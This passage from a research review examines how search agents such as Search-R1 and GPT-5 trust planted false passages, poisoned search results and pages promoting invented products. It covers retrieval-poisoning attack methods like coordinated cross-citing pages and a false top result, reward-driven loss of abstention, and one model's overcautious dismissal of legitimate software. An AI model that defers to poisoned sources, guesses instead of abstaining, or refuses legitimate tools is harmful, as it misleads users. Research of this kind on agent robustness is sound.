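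The wording of the false passages does little to show that they are false. The researchers also made a true version of each passage, identical except that it gave the right answer. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could barely tell the two versions apart, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two language models wrote the passages, Qwen3-32B for 507 of the questions and Phi-4 for the other 607, so the results don't depend on one model's style.

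To do well on this test, an agent therefore has to search for the other facts in the question, as a person would by looking up Hearst, because inspecting a passage isn't enough. As in training, the search results don't include the site, author or date. The audit is a good test of default trust, but it can't show whether an agent would treat a shop's page differently from an encyclopedia's.

### How many answers changed

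Across Search-R1 and the untrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, one copy of a false passage overturned 29% to 48% of correct answers, and eight copies overturned 58% to 66%. Larger models were no more resistant. With eight copies, the 32-billion-parameter model deferred to the false passage on 63% of the questions it had answered correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 61%.

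Search-R1 deferred the most at every number of copies, from 48% with one copy to 66% with eight. That is four to five points more than its base model. Yang and colleagues also retrained the base model with the Search-R1 recipe on their own multi-hop questions. In two runs with different random seeds, deference with eight copies was between 63% and 69%.

Adding eight true copies of the passages raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while adding eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Search-R1 made 2.49 searches per question on the unaltered corpus, 1.89 with false copies and 1.91 with true ones. It seems to stop as soon as a passage states an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

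### How the copies win

The researchers split each agent's originally correct answers by whether it retrieved the true passage after they added the copies. The table compares the untrained 7-billion-parameter model with the version they retrained using exact-match rewards.

| | False copies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the true passage | 1 | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| | 3 | 26.3% | 42.7% |
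| | 8 | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Deferred after retrieving it | 1 | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| | 3 | 31.4% | 42.5% |
| | 8 | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Deferred after missing it | 1 | 52.2% | 56.8% |
| | 3 | 67.1% | 72.2% |
| | 8 | 69.7% | 81.9% |

Agents that saw the true passage resisted eight copies of the false one about as well as a single copy. Most agents facing eight copies never saw the true passage. A search returns only three passages, so three copies can fill the results, and an agent that repeats a similar query will probably get copies again. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail to acquire the evidence but weigh it well once they have it.

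The trained agent found the true passage more often than the untrained model at every number of copies. With a single copy, it was also less likely to defer after finding the true passage. When it missed the true passage, however, it deferred more often in every case.

With eight copies, these effects act in opposite directions, and their sizes can be estimated from the table. Overall deference is about 62% for the untrained model and about 67% for the trained agent. If the untrained model had found the true passage as often as the trained agent did, and otherwise behaved as before, its deference would have been about 58%. Better searching therefore lowered deference by about four points, while a greater readiness to adopt the false answer raised it by about nine, nearly all on questions where the agent had missed the true passage.

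These percentages rest on few questions. The untrained model answered only about 198 of the 1,114 questions correctly before false passages were added, so its 30.8% comes from about 40 questions. The questions on which an agent finds the true passage despite eight copies of the false one are also likely to be easier, with a true passage that ranks high or a false answer that looks odd. On the questions where an agent missed the true passage, it might have done worse than the table suggests even if it had seen that passage.

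In another experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers blocked Search-R1 from answering until it had made three searches, and hid any passage it had already seen so that new ones could come up. Compared with a run that only hid the seen passages, the forced searches cut deference from 40.3% to 20.2% with one copy of the false passage and from 59.6% to 36.0% with three. With eight copies, deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%, although the agent reached the true passage on 29.5% of questions instead of 14.0%.

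Yang and colleagues explain that agents spent the extra searches confirming the false answer, and still gave the answer in the eight copies after retrieving the true passage. That last finding fits badly with their claim that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. The agents' difficulty is probably mostly in finding the evidence, but partly in weighing it.

The habit of confirming a false answer also appears in an example where the agent was not forced to search. The question was who wrote the song sung by the performer of *The Story*. The reference answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the false copies name Tim Hanseroth, who also plays with the singer Brandi Carlile. Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he does write songs for Carlile, and gave his name as the answer. This second search might look like checking, but it could never have turned up Phil Hanseroth's claim to the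 song.

Raising the search limit from four to eight made little difference by itself. Search-R1 still stopped after about two searches and deferred on 66.2% of its correct answers.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on the same 830 questions, without planted falsehoods. On 366 of the questions, some agents retrieved the listed evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others, which supports the idea that reaching the evidence decides the outcome. The successful agents also made 14 fewer searches on average where agents disagreed. Long searches were more often a sign of being lost than of being careful, so the number of searches is a poor measure of how critically an agent reads.

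### How much of the deference comes from training

The base models were already very easily misled. When eight copies of a false passage were added, the 7-billion-parameter base model lost about three in five of its correct answers. Search-R1 lost only four or five points more, and whether that difference comes from the search training depends on several details of the comparison.

The most obvious problem is that Search-R1 ran with its official prompt, while the untrained models had one that allowed them to abstain. Since an abstention doesn't count as deference, this difference alone could produce a gap. The second row of the table below shows results from a run in the appendix in which Search-R1 got the prompt that allows abstention. In that row, already-seen passages were also hidden from both models.

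| Comparison | 1 copy | 3 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1, different prompts | 41.9 → 46.0 | 57.2 → 63.3 | 58.8 → 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1, both allowed to abstain | 41.0 → 42.8 | 57.8 → 59.8 | 60.1 → 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 41.9 → 35.2 | 57.2 → 59.5 | 58.8 → 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, retrained | 40.7 → 42.7 | 67.0 → 69.4 | 62.5 → 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained | 37.3 → 33.8 | 67.5 → 61.3 | 70.0 → 66.7 |

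Each cell gives deference in per cent before and after search training. When Search-R1 and its base model get the same prompt, the gap between them shrinks to about two points with one or three copies of the false passage, but stays at about six with eight. The prompt therefore explains only part of the gap. Prompt wording doesn't seem to have much effect here, since the untrained model's deference with eight copies was 61.0% with a defensive prompt and 58.8% without it.

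The first row gives a gap of ten points with eight copies, but the audit itself reports 66% for Search-R1 and 61% for its base model, a gap of five. Both results are for the same models and questions, so they presumably come from separate runs, and the difference between them gives some idea of how much the numbers vary by chance. Such variation is expected because the samples are small. Search-R1 answered about 295 of the questions correctly on the unaltered corpus, and its base model about 198. With samples of that size, two models equally susceptible to false passages would often differ by four or five points, but by more than about nine points only once in twenty comparisons.

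The two samples also contain different questions. Search-R1 gets about a hundred more answers right, presumably because it searches better, and false copies can displace answers that depend on finding one particular passage. The base model's set probably has a larger share of answers it already knew. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered correctly on the unaltered corpus. Despite its extra deference, Search-R1 still answered more of all the questions correctly with eight false copies, 6.8% against 5.5% for its base model.

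The gap with eight copies appears in every comparison that starts from a Qwen2.5 model, and it also appears when the researchers replace E5 with another retriever. With BGE, Search-R1 deferred on 72.2% and its base model on 61.7%. With BM25, an older method that matches words instead of vectors, the figures were 64.1% and 60.6%. These tests reuse the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than separate experiments would be, but so many differences in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

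The paper's claim that reinforcement learning amplifies deference is still too general. Llama-3.1-8B deferred less after training, however many copies of the false passage were added. The retrained Qwen2.5-7B deferred less with one copy, probably because it had become much better at finding the true passage, and a single false copy leaves room for that passage in the results. The safest reading is that this training makes Qwen2.5 models somewhat more likely to adopt a false claim that many passages repeat.

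The starting model may matter as much as the search training. AutoRefine, another agent trained by reinforcement learning, comes in two versions. With eight copies, the version built on an instruction-tuned model deferred on 72.2% of its correct answers, and the version built on a model without that tuning deferred on 59.8%. R1-Searcher deferred on 61.9% with eight copies and 33.3% with one, the lowest single-copy rate of the seven released agents in the test.

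Another of the paper's conditions comes closer to measuring trust in a single passage. The researchers edited the true passage to state a wrong answer, without adding copies, and counted that answer as correct to test whether an agent would update when its source changed. In terms of trust, the same behaviour is belief in a false passage. Search-R1 gave the edited answer on about 17% of the questions and its base model on about 9%. These figures are about two thirds of Search-R1's accuracy on the unaltered corpus and half of the base model's. Search-R1 is better at finding passages and less likely to abstain, and either could account for some of the difference. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if the training rewards a model for following the text.

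These results don't isolate the effect of the clean corpus, because Search-R1 and the retrained models in the table were all trained on the ordinary 2018 copy of Wikipedia with exact-match scoring.

### What happened to abstention

The change in abstention is much larger than the change in deference. For this test the researchers removed the passage that states the answer. To rule out other sources, they searched the collection with the question, the answer and the text of the removed passage, and hid what they found until nothing relevant came up. An agent should then admit that it can't answer. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, its rate fell to 3–14%, depending on the run. A drop is expected when wrong guesses aren't penalized, because guessing can then only increase the expected reward.

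However, the untrained model's abstentions depended little on whether the evidence was present. Yang and colleagues found that every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact. The untrained model must therefore have declined about two questions in five even when the answer was available. Training removed a general reluctance to answer, since the model had little calibrated caution to begin with.

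The released Search-R1 also kept more of this reluctance than its usual behaviour suggests. With its official prompt, it abstained on 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence. With the prompt that allows abstention, it abstained on 36.6% of them, and on 30.2% of the same questions with the evidence intact. The retrained models lost nearly all of their reluctance because they were trained with the option to abstain but never rewarded for using it. Search-R1 was trained without that option, which may be why some of its reluctance survived. People who deploy such an agent could recover some of it by changing the prompt, but because the two abstention rates differ by only about six points, most of the abstentions would be on questions it could have answered.

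Results from other groups add little to the comparison of agents before and after training. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, agents trained only on the correctness of their answers refused between 0.2% and 1.7% of questions. Some of these agents started from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 example searches. That model refused no questions, so reinforcement learning could not have lowered its refusal rate.

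The trained models may also defer more partly because they abstain less. When copies of the false passage push the true one out of the results, a model that is willing to abstain can decline to answer, an option that a model trained to always answer lacks. The results across the models fit this explanation. Both Qwen2.5 models abstained often before training and deferred more with eight copies afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on only 5.0% of the deleted-evidence questions before training, and its deference did not rise.

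One exception is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with a penalty for wrong answers. It still abstained on 32.5% of the deleted-evidence questions, where no passage contained an answer, but it deferred to the false answer in 84.5% of the cases where it had missed the true passage, more than the version trained without the penalty.

### Agents that skip over what they retrieve

So far the evidence shows agents adopting retrieved claims too easily. Other measurements suggest that the same kind of agent often makes little use of what it retrieves. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, scored Search-R1 and ReSearch, another agent that reinforcement learning trained to search. They split each rollout into its reasoning, queries, search results and answer, and defined three measures of faithfulness:

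- Information-Think faithfulness is whether the reasoning that follows a search result draws on that result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as judge and failed any reasoning that ignored the passages, contradicted them or made claims they don't support.
- Think-Search faithfulness is whether each query follows from the reasoning just before it.
- Think-Answer faithfulness is whether the last stretch of reasoning supports the final answer. In the scores below, this means that the answer appears there word for word.

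| | Search-R1, Natural Questions | ReSearch, Natural Questions | Search-R1, HotpotQA | ReSearch, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-Think | 0.685 | 0.707 | 0.564 | 0.586 |
| Think-Search | 0.935 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| Think-Answer | 0.808 | 0.877 | 0.774 | 0.912 |

The agents mostly searched for what their reasoning said they needed and gave answers that matched it. Their reasoning was less consistent with the passages. On HotpotQA, the judge failed each agent on this in more than 40% of cases.

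An agent that believes a passage can still score low, because the judge counts it as a failure if the agent takes a name from the text without discussing the passage. One version of Search-R1, which earned an additional reward for correct formatting, scored only 0.236 on HotpotQA but answered as many questions correctly as the ordinary version. Xu and colleagues read its rollouts and found that after receiving search results, it often went straight to the next query without writing anything about them. Search-R1 must be using much of what it retrieves, because it does far better on HotpotQA than the same kind of model trained without a search engine.

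Some low scores may also come from searches that returned nothing useful. Xu and colleagues scored Search-R1 on seven question sets using a smaller model trained to imitate the judge, and the average was 0.608. The lowest score by a wide margin was 0.349, on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the set most affected by documents missing from the 2018 copy. Without a relevant passage, an agent has to reason from memory or guess, and a judge will rightly find that its reasoning has no basis in the search results.

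The measurements are also imprecise. Search-R1's Information-Think score on HotpotQA is 0.564 when judged by Claude and 0.614 in the seven-set run, so two-point gaps between agents are not meaningful. One author checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the imitation model on 92%. More importantly, the study did not score an untrained model, so the results don't show whether search training made agents better or worse at using what they read.

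An agent can both ignore retrieved passages and trust them too much. It may copy an answer that a passage states outright, which takes almost no reasoning, but guess from memory when it would have to combine two passages that each hold half the answer. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) reports that agents answered many HotpotQA questions from memory even though every document they received was false. The study did not test the trained agents' base models.

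### Other models before and after training

A few more papers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning with search, mostly without adding false passages. They help in judging which of the audit's findings are likely to hold elsewhere.

An agent has to search widely to get past eight copies of a false claim, for example by searching for Hearst instead of Flannery. In *KARL* (2026), training made an agent based on the model GLM 4.5 Air search more widely. The trained agent retrieved 37% more distinct documents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed collection of documents, and 8% more on a biomedical set. On BrowseComp-Plus, training raised accuracy whether the agent had found all, some or none of the true documents. The trained agent also made far fewer searches after it had everything it needed.

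*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for AutoRefine and another agent, ReSeek. Both issued fewer distinct queries as training went on, while the paper's own agent rose to more than six per question. The comparison may be biased because the paper is promoting a competing method, but the contrast with *KARL* suggests that early stopping results from particular training set-ups rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

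Training can also increase reliance on memory. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images and can choose whether to search. On two question sets, the trained model gave more correct answers without searching than its base model did. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model learned to search only for facts it lacks. The result doesn't show whether the model also became more willing to contradict a false page, because an agent that doesn't search never sees the page.

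The one comparison that includes wrong passages points in the opposite direction from the audit. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) studied models that receive passages with the question and don't search for themselves. The untrained model answered 8.1% of questions correctly when given deliberately misleading passages and 25.8% of the same questions correctly without any passages, so the passages led it to miss questions it could otherwise answer. Ordinary GRPO training with retrieved text raised its accuracy with the misleading passages to 19.7%.

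Reinforcement learning more than doubled this model's resistance to false text, although the model would still have done better without the passages. The training data probably explains the improvement. The paper describes a mixture of good and bad passages and reports that all the methods it compares used the same data, so the GRPO model probably lost reward during training when it believed bad passages. An agent that trains on Wikipedia rarely has that experience. The result is only indirect evidence about search agents, because the experiment did not include a model trained only on good passages, and its models never had to decide whether to search again.

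## Whether agents trained in other ways trust unreliable pages too

Search-R1 gives up many of its correct answers when several passages repeat the same false claim, but its untrained base model gives up nearly as many. If agents that learned to search in other ways trust unreliable pages as readily, training on Wikipedia's clean text can't be the only cause of over-trust, and it may be a minor one.

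### Twelve agents and an artificial search engine

The best comparison of differently trained agents is DeepStress, from July 2026. Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which writes one document of about 100 words for every query. Three settings control whether each document has a trustworthy-looking source, is relevant to the query, and gets its facts right.

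The program makes a source look untrustworthy by picking a web address from a list of misleading sites and asking for sensational prose. One query was about Claude Debussy's use of orchestral colour. The untrustworthy document opens with "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game", but its description of his music is correct. The false document soberly describes Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents, and their judgments matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factual accuracy.

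The researchers tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, allowing up to 100 searches per question. Three of the systems learned to search on Wikipedia: Search-R1, AutoRefine and the version of ASearcher trained on a local corpus. SpiqaDR, which the researchers built, trained on a fixed collection of machine-learning papers. DR-Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent, trained to write long reports with citations, with rewards based on written grading criteria. The researchers ran it both with and without reasoning. The other six systems were OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort.

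Each table cell gives the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining answers, in that order. In the remaining runs, the agent used up its searches or did not answer in the required format.

| System | Reliable documents | True, but from a dubious-looking source | False, but from a respectable-looking source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (Wikipedia) | 80.2 / 19.5 / 0.2 | 79.0 / 21.0 / 0.0 | 10.5 / 89.5 / 0.0 |
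| AutoRefine (Wikipedia) | 67.4 / 14.4 / 0.0 | 70.2 / 16.0 / 0.0 | 6.5 / 65.0 / 0.0 |
| ASearcher, local version (Wikipedia) | 16.5 / 41.5 / 0.0 | 17.8 / 44.0 / 0.0 | 11.5 / 45.8 / 0.0 |
| SpiqaDR (scientific papers) | 61.0 / 30.5 / 8.5 | 63.7 / 29.8 / 6.5 | 4.8 / 79.8 / 15.2 |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8 / 28.4 / 0.0 | 40.9 / 20.5 / 0.3 | 11.1 / 59.1 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium effort | 82.8 / 13.8 / 2.8 | 76.0 / 10.2 / 11.8 | 23.8 / 44.0 / 30.8 |
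| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 81.0 / 12.0 / 5.0 | 68.0 / 11.5 / 4.8 | 30.5 / 32.8 / 30.2 |

The Wikipedia-trained agents and SpiqaDR hardly reacted to dubious-looking sources. The GPT-5 agents reacted by abstaining or searching further. GPT-5 mini at medium effort used up all 100 searches on 15.8% of questions, compared with 2.0% when the sources looked respectable. The GPT-5 agents and DR-Tulu also named a particular site or publisher in their queries more often. DR-Tulu's accuracy fell by 19 points, mostly because it more often failed to produce an answer in the required format, so it is hard to tell whether it recognized the sources as dubious. Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never expressed doubt about a document in the sampled reasoning steps.

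We would expect this pattern if training on a clean corpus made agents fail to notice warning signs, but the test has several limits. The facts in the dubious-looking documents were true, so an agent that ignored the warning signs got the best score. An agent that noticed them had no better source, because every further search returned another document of the same kind. The researchers also gave each agent documents in its usual format. Search-R1's format leaves out the web address, so the sensational prose may have been the only warning sign that agent saw.

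ASearcher's results are of little use for judging whether it trusts unreliable pages. Even with perfect documents, it answered only 16.5% of the questions correctly and often gave no valid answer, so its accuracy could not fall much with unreliable ones.

### Answers from memory when every document is false

When the documents were false, eleven of the twelve systems gave a wrong answer in 26% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 mini at high effort did so in only 8.2%, mainly because it used up its searches without answering in 63.5% of runs. The GPT-5 agents also gave more correct answers than the rest, but they could already answer more questions without searching. When Rousseau and colleagues asked the same questions without a search tool, GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 66% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 32% for Search-R1 and 25% for AutoRefine. On BrowseComp-Plus, no system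 answered more than 2% correctly.

GPT-5 mini answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly when its search tool returned only false documents. The twelve systems averaged 33.8% on HotpotQA and 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus. Almost none of Search-R1's correct answers can have come from BrowseComp-Plus, so its 10.5% in the table works out to about 21% on HotpotQA. With the false documents, Search-R1 therefore lost about a third of the answers it could have given without searching, AutoRefine lost about half, and GPT-5 mini lost less than a tenth.

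Part of the gap probably reflects differences in knowledge rather than in scepticism. The errors in these documents are severe, and a model that already knows who Debussy was will more easily reject a document that says he played the harpsichord. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that nobody should evaluate search agents on HotpotQA without also measuring what they can answer from memory.

The condition in which each document has a 50% chance of being false better tests how agents weigh evidence. Because the true documents agree with one another while the false ones may not, an agent can search several times and see which claim recurs. If an agent believed the first document that stated an answer, its accuracy would be about midway between its scores with all true and all false documents. AutoRefine and SpiqaDR scored almost exactly at that midpoint. Search-R1 beat it by about 6 points, DR-Tulu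 by 8, and GPT-5 nano and mini at medium effort by 12 to 13. The midpoint is a rough baseline, since many of the questions need more than one document, but the results suggest that the smaller agents did little to compare sources.

Rousseau and colleagues suggest that narrow reinforcement-learning rewards produce brittle models, while the scale and variety of GPT training help models cope. Results in their appendix make this less certain. They tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes in the same simulator, with instruction tuning but no search training. These models are close relatives of the ones that Search-R1 and AutoRefine started from, though not identical to them. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 63% of questions correctly with reliable documents, but only 29% on average across the conditions with dubious-looking, irrelevant and false ones. Search-R1 fell from 80% to 35%, so both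 models lost a little over half of their accuracy.

The agents differed more in how often they gave no answer. Rousseau and colleagues report a second score, which gives full credit for a correct answer and, when the documents are bad, also for abstaining or running out of searches. Subtracting accuracy from this score gives the share of runs with bad documents that ended without an answer, which was roughly 13% to 16% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and about 2% for Search-R1.

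The clean corpus does not clearly explain that drop. SpiqaDR trained on scientific papers, which are also uniform and fairly reliable, yet it declined to answer in more than a fifth of the runs, about as often as the Qwen2.5 model it started from. AutoRefine, which is the same size, never declined. It started from a model without instruction tuning and used a different prompt and reward. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, allowing abstention in the prompt was enough to make Search-R1 decline far more often. An agent's prompt may therefore explain more of this difference than the text it trained on.

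### One false article at the top of the results

The GPT-5 agents look careful in DeepStress, but they do much worse when the search engine puts one plausible false article above many true ones. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The companies, laws and events are invented, so no model can know them from its earlier training. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587.

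An agent could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds. Each search returned ten results, each with a title, a short extract and the site's name. In the altered version, the first search also returned one false article at the top of the list. The rest of the collection stayed the same, and the prompt included instructions to be sceptical and check claims against several sources.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it | Share of accuracy lost |
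|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either version. People who used the same search tool on 50 of the questions got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, so it was possible to find the true answers.

One question asks for the maximum fine under an imaginary law. At least four independent articles give $2.5 million, and one false article gives $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the top article and answered $8.7 million, stating 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, so it hardly searched more when one article contradicted the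 others.

In the audit by Yang and colleagues, a single false passage overturned about half of Search-R1's correct answers, a smaller share than any of these four models lost. That doesn't mean Search-R1 is more careful, because the tests differed. The four models always saw the false article first and had no memory to fall back on, whereas a false passage in the audit had to rank high enough to appear in the results. The four models are also old by now, since even GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Still, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, before Search-R1 existed, lost the largest share.

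Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a page's position as a sign of its quality. They tested only the top position, so their experiment can't show whether the same article would have done less harm in a lower position.

### Planted recommendations

A later study found much larger differences between models. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models with SearchGEO, a set of 44 requests for advice on health, money, law and consumer technology. The researchers mixed, in six ways, invented pages promoting a particular product or service into real Google results, and counted how often the agent's answer recommended it.

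Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product. GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%, and the average over the 13 models was 13.4%. Some of the variation is between larger and smaller models from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the product in 12.5% of cases, and DeepSeek's smaller V4 model did so about twice as often as the larger one. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most resistant model in the test, recommended it in 21.2% of cases, more often than the smallest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

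The most resistant models also resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4 mini made only 1.36 searches per case, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mostly on what it already knew. If so, its resistance is weak evidence of how it judges pages.

Instructions hidden in a page's code rarely worked on any model. Pages that imitated evidence worked much better. A single page that seemed to come from an institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, several apparently independent pages that agreed 24.8%, and a group of pages that cited one another 37.2%. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three when the pages seemed to come from different sources. Copies of a single source had no such effect, and the pages' position in the list made no significant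 difference.

That last result fits poorly with Shah and Ozgur's suspicion about the top position, but it comes from one model and from requests for advice rather than questions with one right answer.

Resistance also had a drawback. Chen and colleagues asked two models which add-ons to install for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. With ordinary search results, GPT-5.4 mini gave a sensible answer in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet gave a useful answer in none of them, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons, which are legitimate. With planted pages, Claude rejected the invented add-on every time and GPT-5.4 mini recommended it every time. On this subject, Claude rejected legitimate software as well as the invented add-on, which shows low default trust rather than calibrated trust.

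### True passages about a neighbouring question

Agents also often fail to reject a true passage that answers a different question, a skill that training on Wikipedia should at least teach. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and rewrote each into a similar-looking question with a different answer. They then added passages that correctly answered the rewritten questions to the search results and asked agents the original ones. In their example, the original question is which film officially won an Oscar, and the added passage truthfully names the film that the presenters first announced by mistake.

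Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across three agents and four benchmarks. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, lost an average of 8.9 points, GPT-5 mini lost 8.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 0.3.

On one benchmark, the added passages appeared in the search results of all 100 runs for both Tongyi and Gemini, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in two. The share of neighbouring answers GPT-5 mini gave fell from 20.7% to 14.3% when it was told to check what each piece of evidence supports before using it.

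Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily misled model in SearchGEO but the most resistant in *Lazy Grounding*. An agent can evidently be good at ignoring passages about the wrong question and bad at doubting pages that promote something, so one test can't replace the other. *Lazy Grounding* didn't include Search-R1 or related agents, so it is still unknown whether training on Wikipedia helps agents ignore passages about a similar but different question.

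### How models weigh sources before any search training

The rival explanation is that default trust comes from earlier training. In pre-training, a model learns to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, and outright contradictions of the earlier text are fairly rare. In instruction tuning, it sees many examples of answering from a supplied document. Neither gives it much reason to doubt what it reads. Shah and Ozgur suggest similar causes, including a habit of reading the top result and then answering, but they call these hypotheses and didn't test them.

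Models without search training do respond to where a claim comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available chat models two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one fact, and asked which was right. They then repeated the question with a source attached to each table and measured the change:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources).

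If a model picks table A half the time without sources, and 70% of the time when A comes from a government office and B from a social media user, its preference for the government source is +0.20. Because the researchers invented both the facts and the sources, the models couldn't rely on memory or on the reputation of a real newspaper.

All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Overall they ranked government offices first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 placed both government offices and newspapers above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, so a model like the one behind Search-R1 already favours more trustworthy sources to some extent before any search training.

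Repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference, which fits the audit's finding that copies of a false passage win. But in SearchGEO, repeating one source made no difference, perhaps because it tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, or because the other results were real pages. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

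Most of the models also answered when they had no basis for choosing. When Qwen2.5-7B had the option of saying that the question can't be answered, it gave that option a probability of only 2.0% without sources and 2.8% with them. It abstained far more often in the audit, even on many questions it could have answered, so how often it abstains seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

An older study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), measured how often models sided with each of several competing paragraphs. A paragraph's similarity to the question strongly predicted this for every model except GPT-4, while readability and range of vocabulary did not predict it. If that holds for Qwen2.5, Search-R1 may have inherited its insensitivity to sensational prose in DeepStress rather than learned it on Wikipedia. A dense retriever also ranks the paragraphs most similar to the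 question highest, so the retriever and the model would both favor these paragraphs even when they are unreliable.

### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

A model may correctly identify the more reliable source and still not use that in its answer. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models, some of them recent, short scenarios in which two sources disagreed, with a record of how often each source's earlier reports had been right. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, separately, which claim the model supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again.

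The swap effect is the share of answers that back the second source's claim when that source has the better record, minus the share that back the claim when the source has the worse record. A model that always follows the better record scores 100, and one that ignores the records scores 0.

| Model | Correctly names the source with the better record | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
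| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All five models identified the better source, but they differed widely in whether this affected their responses. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to whether reports came from independent observations, with effects of 70.2 and 55.0 points. These scenarios have no correct answer until someone verifies the facts, so a low swap effect isn't always a mistake. But if a model identifies the better source and then ignores that judgment, more knowledge about websites wouldn't fix the problem.

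Instructions helped the larger models. The researchers gave three Qwen models the evidence as a structured list, then added an explicit rule for weighing it. The rule raised the swap effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points in the two 27-billion-parameter models. The 9-billion-parameter model, which is closer in size to most open search agents, showed no comparable change.

### What the comparison says about the corpus

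Judging by these studies, an agent probably doesn't need to train on a clean corpus to over-trust what it reads. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2.5 models without added search training all readily accept false claims, and nothing published suggests that Wikipedia-only search training is the reason. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't disclose enough about their training to rule out that clean collections contributed, so the best evidence comes from the open models.

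Over-trust has other causes, but the training corpus may still contribute to it. Search-R1 and AutoRefine ignored the look of a source more completely than the GPT-5 agents, as the clean-corpus explanation predicts. But they are also smaller, have less knowledge, started from different models, and use different prompts and rewards, and any of these differences could produce the same gap. SpiqaDR, which was trained on a different collection and with a different reward, ignored the look of a source as completely as Search-R1 and AutoRefine did.

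In SearchGEO, the most and least trusting models were 31 points apart, which suggests how much training can matter. Search-R1 and its base model were only a few points apart in the audit. The two tests measure different things, but choices made before or alongside search training probably affect trust more than the search training itself does.

Search training on Wikipedia could still weaken the preference for credible sources that Qwen2.5-7B starts with, and none of these tests would detect it. Running Schuster and colleagues' test on Search-R1 and its base model would measure this, with no search engine or new training needed. A weaker preference in Search-R1 would show that search training had reduced it, but not whether the corpus or the reward was responsible.

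## What changes when the training corpus or the reward changes

Agents from different groups differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the corpus. Changing one part of the training and testing the result is more informative. Researchers have trained search agents on live web results, on results made up by a language model, and on altered copies of Wikipedia, and they have also changed the reward. Most measured only how many questions the agent answered correctly.

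### From Wikipedia to the live web

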